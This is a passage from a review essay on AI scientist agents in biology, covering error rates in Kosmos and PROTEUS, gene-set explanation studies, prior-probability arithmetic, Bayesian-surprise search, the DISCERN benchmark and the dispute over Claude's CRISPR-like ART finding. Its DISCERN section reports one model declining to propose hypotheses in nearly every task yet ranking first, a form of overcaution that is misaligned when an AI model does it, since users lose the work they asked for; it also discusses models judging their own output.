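The synthesis figure is harder to compare with the others because the experts were told to assume that a summary of the relevant results was correct. They judged only whether the interpretation was a reasonable inference, so the 57.9% doesn't account for errors in the underlying results. If a synthesis statement rests on one data analysis, and errors in analysis and interpretation are independent, the analysis and the interpretation are both sound only about half the time (0.855 × 0.579 ≈ 0.50). A reasonable inference may also turn out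 to be false when tested.

In one published example, from the run on cooled mouse brains, Kosmos reported a strong negative correlation between carnosine, a small molecule, and the share of certain unsaturated fats. The expert found that Kosmos had apparently mixed up values for some mice, and that the correct correlation was not significant (p ≈ 0.3). In a synthesis statement from the same run, Kosmos concluded that cooled brains remodel their membranes to cope with the cold. The unsaturated share was 0.310 in the cooled mice, 0.306 in the untreated mice and 0.300 in the mice kept warm. The expert judged the difference too small to support the conclusion, although its direction was plausible because unsaturated fats keep membranes fluid at low temperatures.

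In a run on heart disease, Kosmos analyzed the data accurately but then gave a doubtful explanation. It used inherited genetic variants to estimate which proteins affect scarring of the heart muscle. Its list of 32 proteins matched the human researchers' list in all but one case, and both ranked the protein SOD2 first. Kosmos then proposed that a variant near the end of the SOD2 gene disrupts a binding site for miR-222, a short RNA that regulates protein production. But current databases predict no miR-222 site at that position. Earlier work shows that miR-222 binds somewhere in this part of the gene's transcript, which probably made the idea seem well founded.

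If the overall accuracy of 79.4% applies, about five of the 25 claims in a typical Kosmos account are wrong on average, whether or not the errors are independent. A wrong link in the middle invalidates the explanation, but a wrong detail about background biology may not.

### Evidence that agents leave unused

A human scientist might notice halfway through a chain that one result contradicts the explanation, and change course. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied how often agents do this, using more than 25,000 runs in eight domains. In one domain, the agent adds reagents to a simulated solution to identify its metal ions. In another, it measures resistance between points to work out a hidden circuit's layout.

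The researchers labelled each step in a balanced sample of runs by its role, such as forming a hypothesis, testing it, gathering evidence or updating a belief. They also recorded which steps referred to which. In 68% of these runs, the agent gathered a result but did not use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. The agent revised a belief in response to evidence against it in only 26% of the runs, and tested one hypothesis in several independent ways in only 7%.

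The 68% is the share of runs in which the agent left at least one result unused, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. A lack of revision isn't always a fault, since an agent whose first idea is correct has nothing to revise. In the tasks that depend most on hypotheses, which are the more relevant comparison, agents left evidence unused in 60% of runs and hypotheses untested in 63%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the runs, although it was also one of the models under study. On 25 runs that people also labelled, it agreed with them 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. Its labels are therefore probably good enough to show the overall pattern.

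It is less clear how far the results apply to omics data. The domains are mostly chemistry, physics and materials science, and none involves a large table of patient data. The agents could usually get a clear answer by running another measurement, whereas PROTEUS and Kosmos can only reanalyse the data they have. The three models tested were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may handle contrary evidence better. But PROTEUS used GPT-4o, so the findings are directly relevant to its hypotheses.

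Ríos-García and colleagues also compared two ways of connecting a model to its tools. This choice explained 1.5% of the variation in success that their statistical model captured, compared with 41.4% for the underlying model's reasoning ability. Their conclusion that better software around the model won't solve the problem goes further than the evidence, because both designs were simple loops. They did not test a separate reviewer like the one in CytoCoScientist, or a rule that forces an agent to respond to each result.

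### Explaining genes that do not belong together

If a model can explain any list of genes, its ability to explain a particular list is no evidence that the genes belong together. Researchers can test whether a model does this by giving it genes chosen at random.

*Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function* (Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues, 2023) asked five models to name the common function of a set of genes and rate their confidence. The models could also answer that the genes were unrelated. GPT-4 gave this answer for 87% of random sets, but was highly or moderately confident about 98% of real ones. It was therefore more than seven times as likely to give a confident name to a real set as to a random one, which made a confident name a useful sign that the set was real. Gemini Pro and Mixtral Instruct were falsely confident about random sets.

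Four scientists also checked 403 sentences that GPT-4 had written about sets from omics experiments, and could fully verify 88%. Most individual statements in the Kosmos audit were also right. An even earlier study, *Gene Set Summarization using Large Language Models* (2023), found that models sometimes added plausible but invented p-values. Agents that run code can calculate real p-values, so this error should now be easier to avoid.

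It is important that a model can decline to propose a hypothesis. PROTEUS's prompt allows the model to write fewer than three hypotheses when there is too little new information, but every research direction ended with exactly three.

*PathGround* (Ye, 2026) looks at less obvious errors. Ye gave 229 artificial gene sets to GPT-4.1 and asked it to name three to five pathways for each, with a reason. Some sets contained only genes from one pathway. Others contained random genes or a few genes from a well-known but different pathway. Ye then checked whether each pathway it named exists in two standard databases and whether enough of the listed genes belong to it, which usually meant at least three genes and more overlap than expected by chance.

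GPT-4.1 named a real pathway in 96.7% of its claims, but the genes supported only 70.8% of the claims. One gene set contained 15 genes from a central energy pathway and three connected with interferon, an immune signal. GPT-4.1 reported interferon signalling, although only two of the genes belong to that pathway. Readers could not have spotted such errors from the wording, because GPT-4.1 gave cautiously worded reasons for 93.8% of unsupported claims and 91.2% of supported ones.

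The order of the genes also affected the model's answers, though it carries no biological information. When Ye shuffled 60 of the lists, GPT-4.1 returned the same set of pathways only 27% of the time. Shuffling changed the answers about as much as deleting a fifth of the genes. In most cases the main pathway stayed and a secondary one changed, so secondary pathways are a poor basis for the next step in an explanation. Ye tested only one full language model, from 2025, and the artificial gene sets are tidier than real data.

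In *From Residuals to Reasons* (2026), researchers had a language model suggest and explain improvements to a simple statistical model of a biochemical dataset. They then swapped the variable names so that each was attached to the wrong column. The language model still gave biochemical explanations, but now about the wrong variables. Two human raters who did not know about the swap flagged 80 of 100 such explanations as inconsistent with the true variables, while three language models used as judges flagged between 55 and 69.

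| Version | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Simple model alone | 0.412 |
| With suggestions, names swapped | 0.487 |
| With suggestions, names hidden | 0.571 |
| With suggestions, correct names | 0.648 |

Correct names helped, so the language model's knowledge was useful. But the suggestions improved the predictions even when the names were wrong, so better predictions alone do not show that the explanation attached to them is true.

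### Whether a chain can be repaired

Defenders of these systems can reply that these problems don't rule out the approach, because a system can check each claim in a chain, remove the ones that fail and test the main alternatives. Human scientists also begin with speculative chains and correct them later.

Some tools already check individual claims. *GeneAgent* first writes an explanation of a gene set, then extracts its claims and looks up the genes in curated databases. It marks each claim as supported, partially supported or refuted, and revises the explanation accordingly. *Knowledge-guided contextual gene set analysis with large language models* describes a system that first runs a standard enrichment analysis, keeps functions with a p-value below 0.001, and then lets the language model choose among them. The model therefore doesn't have to generate a function itself, though it can still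 pick a misleading one.

Checking each link could make a chain much more reliable. If a check catches half of the wrong links and rejects none of the correct ones, the share of correct links among those that pass rises from 85.5% to 92.2%. The chance that all five links of a chain are right rises from 46% to 67%, if errors are independent and the check works equally well on every link. A check that catches nine out of ten wrong links raises that chance to 92%. A checker built on the same language model, like ASCollab's reviewers, would probably catch fewer.

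A system has to test rival explanations as well as individual links, because checking each link does not show how they fit together. The results of these tests can depend heavily on the controls used. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) looked for signs of gene regulation inside neural networks trained on biological data. The weaker controls shuffled the data freely, while the strictest shuffled labels only among gene pairs with similar correlation and similar numbers of neighbours, to test whether genes being active together could explain the signal. Many results that looked convincing with the weaker controls disappeared with the stronger ones.

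Several checks of the HFM1 hypothesis would need no new data. An analyst could count the tumours with HFM1 variants and repeat the tests without the normal tissue. Adjusting for the total number of mutations in each tumour would test whether poor DNA repair came first. The analyst could also check whether the association between HFM1 and HMGXB4 shrinks after adjusting for PFDN6, using only samples with all three measurements. If prefoldin is disrupted, its other parts and the DNA repair proteins that supposedly depend on it may also be less abundant. The dataset covers more than 12,000 proteins, so it probably includes many of these.

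These tests are useful because the hypothesis could fail any of them. Even if it passed them all, the direction of some links would remain uncertain. A laboratory would then have to reduce PFDN6 in kidney cells and see whether HMGXB4 changes. Robots have tested hypotheses in a similar way by altering yeast.

Database checks also work best for links that biologists already know, because a database can't confirm a connection that nobody has reported. A strict checker would approve the statement that PFDN6 is part of prefoldin and reject the proposed connection between HFM1 and PFDN6 as unsupported, even if that connection were real. A system that removes every unsupported link will produce more reliable explanations but few new discoveries.

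## Novelty and agreement with the published literature

A hypothesis that agrees with published work is usually more likely to be true than one nobody has proposed, but scientists learn less from it. The chance that a significant result is true depends partly on how plausible the hypothesis was before the test. Strict checks against databases make the conflict between plausibility and novelty easier to see, but they don't cause it.

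### From prior probability to the chance of being right

The prior probability, π, is the probability that a hypothesis is true before anyone tests it. A test of a true hypothesis gives a significant result with a probability equal to its power. A test of a false hypothesis does so with probability α, the significance threshold. Among all tests, a share of π × power are therefore true positives and a share of (1 − π) × α are false positives, so

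P(true, given a significant result) = (π × power) / [π × power + (1 − π) × α].

Suppose a system tests 1,000 hypotheses with a power of 0.8 and a significance threshold of 0.05. If the prior probability that a hypothesis is true is 1%, the tests detect eight of the ten true hypotheses. About 50 of the 990 false ones also pass, so only 14% of the significant results are true. If the prior probability is 30%, 240 true hypotheses and 35 false ones pass, so 87% of the significant results are true.

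| Prior probability | Power 0.8, threshold 0.05 | Power 0.3, threshold 0.05 | Power 0.8, threshold 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 44% |
| 1% | 14% | 6% | 89% |
| 10% | 64% | 40% | 99% |
| 30% | 87% | 72% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 94% | 86% | 99.9% |

Keeping the power at 0.8 with a threshold of 0.001 takes about 2.2 times as many patients. With the original number of patients, the power would fall to about 0.3, so a stricter threshold alone may not solve as much of the problem as the last column suggests.

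A significant result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by power/α, which is 16 in the first column. A hypothesis therefore needs a prior probability above about 6% (odds of 1 to 16) to be more likely true than false after one significant test. An implausible hypothesis can still become credible, but it needs more confirmation than a familiar one. If the prior is 1%, one significant result raises the probability to 14%, and a second significant result on independent data multiplies the odds by 16 again, raising it to 72%.

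These figures assume that the tests' actual false-positive rates match their nominal rates. In the simulation by Ognibene and colleagues, searching for the best cut-off between high and low levels of a molecule raised the false-positive rate to about 37%. Even if such a search detected every real effect, a positive result would multiply the odds that a hypothesis is true by only 2.7, raising a 30% prior probability to 54% instead of 87%.

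Nobody knows the prior probability of a typical omics hypothesis, and agreement with the literature is only a rough guide to it. Published findings can be false, and a shortage of papers about a gene may only mean that few people have studied it. A hypothesis can be new because nobody has tested it or because it contradicts earlier findings. An untested link between two proteins in the same pathway may be quite plausible, while a claim that contradicts 20 careful studies probably isn't. A system that scores both as "novel" loses the information that matters most for judging whether they are true.

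### Systems that repeat what is already known

A system can avoid implausible hypotheses by proposing only what the literature already suggests. Its claims would then be reliable, but scientists would learn little from them.

Suppose a system tests 900 new hypotheses with a prior probability of 1% and 100 familiar ones with a prior of 30%. With the same power and threshold as before, about 79 hypotheses pass and 39% of them are true. If the system then discards everything that lacks support in the literature, the share of true findings rises to 87%, but the filter also removes all seven true findings that were new.

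An accuracy figure alone doesn't show whether a system's findings are new. In the Kosmos audit, for instance, a statement counted as supported whether it was a discovery or common knowledge. A system could raise its score in such an audit by adding background facts to its reports.

Familiar beliefs can also influence the analysis itself. In the immigration experiment by Miao and colleagues, one agent looked for a flaw in a result that conflicted with its assigned belief. An agent that questions only unexpected results will gradually remove them from its reports, even if each check is reasonable. Its findings will then agree with the literature partly because it stops checking when a result matches what it expected from the literature.

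Agreement is also easy to count twice, because papers that suggested a hypothesis have already raised its prior probability and can't then confirm it.

### How PROTEUS scored its own hypotheses

Qu and colleagues tried to measure both novelty and agreement with the literature for the 360 hypotheses that PROTEUS produced. For each hypothesis, they retrieved related articles from PubMed and asked GPT-4o to write an analysis and give a score from 0 to 5, using a separate prompt for each of five qualities.

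| Quality | Most common score | What that score means in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Literature alignment | 3 | Generally agrees with the literature, with notable discrepancies or gaps |
| Logical coherence | 3 | Generally sound, with a few minor logical leaps |
| Scientific novelty | 4 | An unreported trend, idea or interpretation |
| Biological significance | 4 | A substantial advance in understanding, or clear clinical potential |
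| General quality | 4 | Well formulated and highly plausible |

More than half of the hypotheses received these scores in every dataset except the one on metastatic colorectal cancer. As a baseline, Qu and colleagues had GPT-4o write its own Python code to investigate research directions taken from PROTEUS. PROTEUS scored higher than two versions of this baseline on all five qualities, and it led by more than one point in general quality.

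Qu and colleagues expected the lower scores for literature alignment, because an original hypothesis should have fewer parallels in published work. This is reasonable, but the scale makes it hard to check. A score of 3 covers both discrepancies and gaps, so a hypothesis that conflicts with some papers can receive the same score as one that nobody has studied, even though the conflicting hypothesis is less likely to be true. It's also unclear what it means for alignment to be "lower" than novelty, since a 3 on one scale and a 4 on the other describe different things.

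Qu and colleagues attribute the lower coherence scores to the number of statistical relationships each hypothesis depends on, since more relationships leave more room for logical errors. That number can't be the whole explanation, however, because PROTEUS's hypotheses scored higher on coherence than those of the baselines, which they describe as less complex. One could test the explanation by comparing short and long hypotheses from PROTEUS itself.

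Besides GPT-4o, Qu and colleagues ran PROTEUS with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1's hypotheses scored slightly higher than GPT-4o's on novelty and significance but lowest of the three models on the other qualities. They also had less support in tests on other patients. The researchers conclude that DeepSeek-R1 produces more novel but less reliable hypotheses, probably because it relies heavily on its own biological knowledge.

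That conclusion fits the probability formula, since less plausible hypotheses should fail more often. But GPT-4o was both a competitor and the judge in this comparison. If it scores reasoning like its own more highly, it would favour itself on coherence and general quality. That bias wouldn't explain DeepSeek-R1's lead on novelty, although GPT-4o may rate ideas as more novel when it would not have produced them itself.

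Qu and colleagues compared the scores with the results of tests on other patients, which were possible for five of the ten datasets. As they required more support from these tests, the average literature alignment score of the remaining hypotheses rose fairly steadily, but the averages for novelty and the other qualities did not rise consistently. One would expect this pattern if familiar hypotheses are more often true. It does not show that novel hypotheses failed more often, because the average novelty score may not have fallen. Most hypotheses also received the same novelty score, which leaves little variation to compare.

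Alignment and external support may also have risen together because the two evaluations, which Qu and colleagues call complementary, are not fully independent. The other patients come from CPTAC, a public collection of cancer data used in many published papers, including the kidney study by Clark and colleagues. If the PubMed search retrieves one of these papers, a hypothesis may agree with both the literature and the external data because both describe the same tumours. GPT-4o also chose which tests to run on the CPTAC data and interpreted the results, and it may do this better for familiar biology.

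### What a model's score of its own work can support

A more basic limitation is that the five prompts give GPT-4o the hypothesis and the PubMed articles but not the statistical results behind the hypothesis. Its scores therefore can't reflect whether a correlation came from 20 patients or 200, or whether PROTEUS searched thousands of proteins to find it. A plausible hypothesis based on a chance correlation would receive the same score as an identical one based on a strong effect.

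The novelty score has a similar weakness. GPT-4o is prompted to do "a thorough PubMed search", but it can only read the articles that the software has already retrieved. If the search misses a paper that reported the same finding, the hypothesis will look new. A poor search therefore lowers the literature alignment score and raises the novelty score, just as an original hypothesis would.

Using the same model as writer and judge can also hide errors. If GPT-4o has learned the wrong function for a protein, it may base an explanation on that error and then rate the explanation as coherent because of the same error. Averaging over 360 hypotheses doesn't remove the error, because the judge makes it every time. Language models may also miss flaws that people notice, as the judges in *From Residuals to Reasons* did with explanations based on swapped variable names.

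The comparison between PROTEUS and its baselines is less vulnerable because GPT-4o wrote the hypotheses on both sides, so a general bias toward its own writing would raise all of these scores. However, PROTEUS's hypotheses draw on more relationships, and the judge may give higher scores for detail rather than quality. The scores suggest that PROTEUS produces more developed hypotheses than the simpler systems, but they can't establish that a hypothesis with a 4 for novelty is new or that one with a 3 for coherence is mostly right.

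Three checks would make the scores much more useful. Biologists could score a sample without seeing GPT-4o's scores, to show whether their scores match. The researchers could also mix in slightly reworded hypotheses from old papers and see whether GPT-4o gives them low scores for novelty. Finally, GPT-4o could score hypotheses generated from shuffled data. If these got the same scores as the real ones, the scores would reflect only the quality of the writing and the plausibility of the biology, and not the evidence.

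### When the evidence contradicts the model

The third level of the DISCERN benchmark directly tests whether an agent can give up an expectation that the evidence contradicts. The agent receives one of 22 dossiers of results from real biological datasets and may propose a hypothesis. Before showing it a dossier with surprising results, Huang and colleagues ask the agent to predict them, and they count the task only if the evidence contradicts the prediction. The tasks that count can therefore differ between models, because models may predict different results.

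Some contradictions were already in the data. Huang and colleagues created others by changing the direction or strength of a well-known relationship, such as the link between a gene and a trait, and recalculating the other statistics to match. They based these changes on problems or exceptions that biologists have documented.

Three other language models then criticise each hypothesis in three rounds, and the agent can defend or revise it. Another language model scores the result for fidelity to the evidence, reasoning and novelty, and the researchers review every response. An agent that declines to propose a hypothesis can earn partial credit if it gives a good reason.

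A hypothesis earns novelty credit only if it adds a substantial idea that is not obvious from the results and proposes an experiment that could distinguish it from other explanations. A statement that an unexpected association "may reflect biology" earns very little credit. The eight models submitted 94 hypotheses, of which 46.8% received no novelty credit and 30.9% received at least two-thirds of the maximum.

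| Model | Hypotheses submitted | Followed contradicting evidence | Average novelty | Level 3 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 20 | 0% | 67 | 72.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 15 of 22 | 57% | 40 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 of 22 | 21% | 42 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 of 21 | 92% | 31 | 69.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 14 of 22 | 57% | 29 | 63.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17 of 21 | 62% | 41 | 63.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12 of 22 | 43% | 17 | 58.4 |
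| GPT-4.1 | 15 of 22 | 36% | 13 | 51.0 |

Kimi K3 accepted the contradicting evidence and proposed a hypothesis in 92.3% of the relevant tasks, while GPT-6 Astra declined to propose one in all of them. Across all the dossiers, Astra cited the evidence as its reason for 14 of its 19 refusals. But as Huang and colleagues also point out, an agent that always declines hasn't shown that it can tell strong evidence from weak. Astra has the highest level 3 score even though it submitted only one hypothesis, so the ranking would mislead someone choosing a model to generate ideas.

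Agents shouldn't always follow the evidence, either. When the researchers have altered a well-known relationship in the data, the agent's original belief is correct and the evidence is false. By the formula above, one ordinary significant result should not overturn a strongly supported belief. For example, studies that link predicted gene activity to disease often get the direction of an effect wrong, so an agent that finds a reversed direction should doubt the method as well as the textbook. A better test would vary the strength of the evidence and check whether agents revise their beliefs more often as it increases.

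Submitting fewer hypotheses did not clearly make them more original. GPT-5.6 Sol submitted four hypotheses and Claude Opus 5 submitted 17, but their average novelty was almost the same. Opus's hypotheses were less faithful to the evidence, averaging 61 out of 100 on that measure compared with 100 for Sol's. Sol and Astra submitted so few hypotheses that one more could change their averages considerably.

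A response from DeepSeek V4 Pro shows that an agent can be both careful and original. It proposed an explanation for two chemical signals on the DNA packaging near the gene DUSP4. The reviewing models pointed out that one measurement covered a much wider region than the other, so the signals might not overlap where the gene is switched on. DeepSeek narrowed its claim and suggested experiments to test whether they overlap and what happens when the gene is less repressed. The response scored 95.7 points. DeepSeek conceded at least one point to the reviewers in 41.7% of its hypotheses, compared with 5.9% for Opus, but its average score was lower. Conceding a point helps only if the criticism is valid and the revision addresses it.

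Novelty means something different in DISCERN than in the PROTEUS scores. Huang and colleagues reward ideas that go beyond the dossier, so a model could receive full novelty credit for a mechanism that biologists described years ago. The team does not claim that any of the hypotheses is new to science, and no laboratory has tested them.

### Searching for surprise

A system that wants new findings needs some way to recognise them during the search. One proposal is Bayesian surprise, which measures how much a result changes what the model believes. If the model gives a hypothesis probability *p* before the experiment and *q* afterwards, the surprise in bits is

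S = q × log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) × log₂[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The surprise is about 2.5 bits if the belief rises from 10% to 90%, but 0.05 bits if it rises from 80% to 90%. A result that already had a high probability therefore scores close to zero, even if it is true.

AutoDiscovery, a system from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), uses this idea to choose what to investigate. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Open-ended Scientific Discovery via Bayesian Surprise*. The system asks a language model many times whether a hypothesis is true, first without the results of an analysis and then with them. It uses the answers to estimate the belief and its uncertainty at each stage, so the full measure compares two distributions instead of two single probabilities.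 A tree search then spends more time on hypotheses related to those that produced large surprises, but still tries other branches.

In tests on 21 datasets from biology, economics and other fields, AutoDiscovery found 5 to 29% more results that the language model scored as surprising than competing search methods did with the same budget. Experts also found about two-thirds of its discoveries surprising. Their judgment matters because a result could otherwise score as surprising only because the model lacks knowledge that experts have. However, a mistaken result can surprise experts too, so their surprise is not evidence that a result is true.

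Searching for surprising results tends to select false positives. Suppose the model's probabilities are well calibrated, so that 5% of the hypotheses to which it assigns a 5% probability are true. With a power of 0.8 and a significance threshold of 0.05, 54% of the significant results for these hypotheses are false. For hypotheses with a 50% probability, only 6% are false. Rewarding surprise shifts the search towards the less probable hypotheses.

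Surprising null results are even less reliable. If the model gives a 95% probability that an effect exists and the test finds nothing, the effect is still real four times out of five, because the test misses 20% of real effects and few of these hypotheses are false. A system that reports such results as refutations of accepted biology will usually be wrong.

The reward also depends on how well the model updates its beliefs. After one significant result, a belief of 5% should rise to about 46%, which is a surprise of 1.0 bit. If the model gives the result too much weight and the belief rises to 95%, the surprise is 3.8 bits, and the search would reward this error nearly four times as much as the correct update.

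Errors in the data and code have a similar effect. Swapped sample labels or a wrong unit can produce an extreme result that no biologist would have predicted, and the search may then explore more hypotheses around it. Kosmos appears to have made this kind of error by mixing up values for some mice.

Surprise is still a sensible way to choose which results to re-examine. The system could withhold the reward until a separately written analysis has reproduced the result and a second group of samples has confirmed it. If neither test is biased, a hypothesis with a 5% prior has about a 93% chance of being true after two independent significant tests. Waiting for confirmation would slow the search, and many omics datasets have no second group of samples.

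### A CRISPR-like system and the question of who found it

Even a true and surprising result may not be new. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a finding from the company's new biology laboratory about bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that stores short sequences between repeats in DNA and uses copies of them as guides to find matching sequences. Biologists first noticed CRISPR as an odd pattern of repeats and later turned it into a tool for editing genes.

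*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search by agents based on Claude Mythos 5. The search began with a single instruction to find new systems that contain a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. One agent planned and carried out each task, and another reviewed it. They collected about 200,000 groups of reverse transcriptases from a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and sent 19 reports to human scientists.

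The discovery came from an agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, not from the scoring. The agent noticed a repeating pattern "by eye", then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before writing its report. The researchers named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 repeats, but has none of the genes that usually accompany CRISPR.

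In the preprint *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue that language models can help find kinds of patterns that nobody thought to look for. An ordinary program can't find these because it sorts sequences by features that someone chose in advance. A human expert can notice them but can't read billions of sequences. PROTEUS is limited in the same way as an ordinary program, since it can look for only 22 kinds of relationship.

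The claim about ART also differs from a correlation in tumour data. A sequence that recurs many times at regular intervals is very unlikely to be a chance result, even after a search through 200,000 groups of enzymes, and anyone with the DNA sequence can check for the repeats. It is therefore fairly easy to establish that the repeats exist, but harder to establish what they do and whether Claude was the first to notice them.

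Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes the novelty of Anthropic's result. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes how the Copenhagen team shared its research with Claude before Anthropic announced a matching result. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre's private account included drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems. Mestre told CNN in October that the two results were "essentially the same finding".

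Mestre does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and he acknowledges that he can't prove it did. He thinks it more likely that people contributed more knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts", and noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

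Anthropic wrote that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Yoon and colleagues support this with records of the agents' sessions, which they say show that Claude found the repeats by examining the DNA directly. They trace this ability to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

The session records are good evidence of how an agent arrived at the pattern, but not of why the researchers chose reverse transcriptases or how much their expertise shaped the instructions and the software around the model. Mestre's side is also hard to assess because his work is unpublished, and Recul notes that outsiders can't yet compare the two sets of evidence. Nothing public so far shows that the Copenhagen files influenced the search, and both groups may have found the pattern independently.

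If two groups notice the same feature independently, the overlap makes the finding less novel but more credible. The second finding adds much less if information passed from one group to the other. Whenever an AI scientist "rediscovers" an unpublished result, the people who run the system need records of what the model could have seen to determine whether it reached the result independently.

The dispute also shows that any automated novelty check can identify a finding as old but can't prove that it is new. The agent searched the literature and apparently found no earlier report of the repeats, but a dissertation draft in a private account doesn't appear in a literature search. This problem is especially likely in an active field, where several groups may have similar results awaiting publication.

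Evidence about what ART does is limited so far. Anthropic's laboratory found that the phage copies the repeats into separate short RNAs. Constantin cites published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. A quarter of an hour into the infection, the short RNAs accounted for up to 8% of all the RNA that came from the phage. Such abundance suggests the repeats have some use. However, the researchers had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results do not demonstrate gene editing or explain the mechanism.

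The system's resemblance to CRISPR could lead readers to assume a familiar function from a measured pattern, as PROTEUS does in its longer explanations. Yoon and colleagues write only that their findings suggest an enzyme directed by a collection of different RNAs. Anthropic's page, updated on 28 October, still describes the system's function as unknown.

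## Tests on other patients, random controls and laboratory experiments

Researchers have tested finished hypotheses from AI systems mainly by looking for the same associations in other patients, comparing results with those from random genes or shuffled labels, and running laboratory experiments. Each kind of test detects only some errors.

| Test | Errors it can expose | Errors that can survive it |
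|---|---|---|
| Other patients | Chance results, results of searching one dataset, faults in one dataset | Confounders present in both groups, wrong direction of cause, steps that nobody measured |
| Random controls | Results that random genes or labels would also give, invalid p-values | Confounding, choosing and testing a gene on the same data |
| Laboratory experiment | Confounding and wrong direction of cause in the step tested | A wrong mechanism, effects that do not carry over to patients |

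### The same associations in other patients

Qu and colleagues found matching patients in the public CPTAC collection for five of the ten cancers that PROTEUS had analysed: kidney cancer, breast cancer, glioblastoma and two types of lung cancer. This allowed them to test 180 of the 360 hypotheses. For each hypothesis, GPT-4o chose from four kinds of analysis:

- the correlation between two molecules
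- the difference in a molecule's level between two groups of patients
- the difference in a molecule's level between tumours with and without a variant of a gene
- a Cox regression of survival on a molecule's level

Software ran the analyses, and GPT-4o then compared each result with the hypothesis. It labelled a result "support" if the effect had the predicted direction and a p-value below 0.05, and "weak support" if only the direction was right. It used "contradict" and "weak contradict" in the same way for effects in the opposite direction.

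In four of the five cancers, "support" and "weak support" together made up more than 70% of the informative results. In kidney cancer and both lung cancers, "support" alone made up nearly 70%. In breast cancer, supporting and contradicting results were almost equally common.

If none of the associations existed, we would expect an even split, because each would point in the predicted direction half the time. The 70% should therefore be compared with 50%. If real associations always point the right way and the others do so half the time, 70% agreement means that only 40% of the tested associations are real (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7). The results for kidney and lung cancer are stronger evidence, because a non-existent association would be significant in the predicted direction only about 2.5% of the time. Most of the associations tested in those cancers probably exist in both groups of patients.

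Qu and colleagues suggest that the breast cancer result was poor because the original dataset was old and small, and not all of it had passed quality checks. Size is unlikely to be the main reason, since that dataset had 106 samples and the glioblastoma dataset had only 88. Data quality is a more plausible explanation. If so, testing on external patients identified hypotheses that were based on faulty data.

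However, real associations are easy to find in tumour data because the levels of many proteins rise and fall together. A test of two proteins may therefore be significant even if the hypothesis is wrong about how they are connected. GPT-4o could also choose tests that any biologist would expect to succeed. For the HFM1 hypothesis about kidney cancer, a correlation between PFDN6 and another subunit of prefoldin would count as support, although it has no bearing on HFM1.

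The percentages are also shares of results, not of hypotheses. A hypothesis with four confirmed links and one refuted link contributes four supporting results and one contradicting result, even if the refuted link was the only new one.

Qu and colleagues ran the same test on hypotheses from their two baselines, simpler systems in which GPT-4o wrote its own code, and found proportions of supporting and contradicting results similar to those for PROTEUS. They had expected this because all the systems analysed the same data with the same software packages. PROTEUS's hypotheses produced more supporting results in total, which Qu and colleagues take as a sign that they were more complex. The larger total means that each hypothesis contained more to test, not that its claims were more often right.

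The test was lenient in some ways. When a clinical feature had several values, the software tried every way of dividing the patients into two groups. Four tumour stages, for example, can be divided in seven ways, so an association that does not exist has seven chances to reach significance. The instructions for judging the results do not mention a correction for multiple testing. GPT-4o also had to name phosphorylated proteins without specifying the phosphorylation site, so the test could not check whether a hypothesis had the right site.

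The test was stricter than PROTEUS's own analysis in one respect, because it related survival to a molecule's measured level without searching for the best cut-off. A finding that depended on such a search would probably have failed.

The researchers could easily produce a more informative baseline by replacing the molecules in each hypothesis with random ones of the same kind. GPT-4o would then test the real and altered hypotheses without being told which were which. If 60% of the results for random hypotheses were supportive, a figure of 70% for PROTEUS would be only slightly better than chance.

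### Kosmos compared with random genes

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) made this kind of comparison for three hypotheses Kosmos had proposed about radiation. They rebuilt each analysis, then repeated it with thousands of genes or gene sets drawn at random from the same data. The p-value is the share of random draws that did at least as well as Kosmos's choice. One hypothesis named two genes, OGT and CDO1, which have separate rows in the table.

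| Kosmos's claim | Data | Result | Random draws that did as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The activity of five DNA repair genes before irradiation predicts the response of genes controlled by p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage | 4 cell lines | Rank correlation −0.40 | 75.6% of 10,000 gene sets | Refuted |
| OGT activity predicts how strongly radiation suppresses one group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% of 10,000 genes | Not significant |
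| CDO1 activity predicts how strongly radiation activates another group | The same 16 lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% of 10,000 genes | Well supported |
| A score based on 12 genes predicts when prostate cancer returns after treatment | 248 patients | Concordance index 0.613, hazard ratio 2.46 | 1.7% of 5,000 signatures for concordance, 37.4% for the hazard ratio | Plausible but uncertain |

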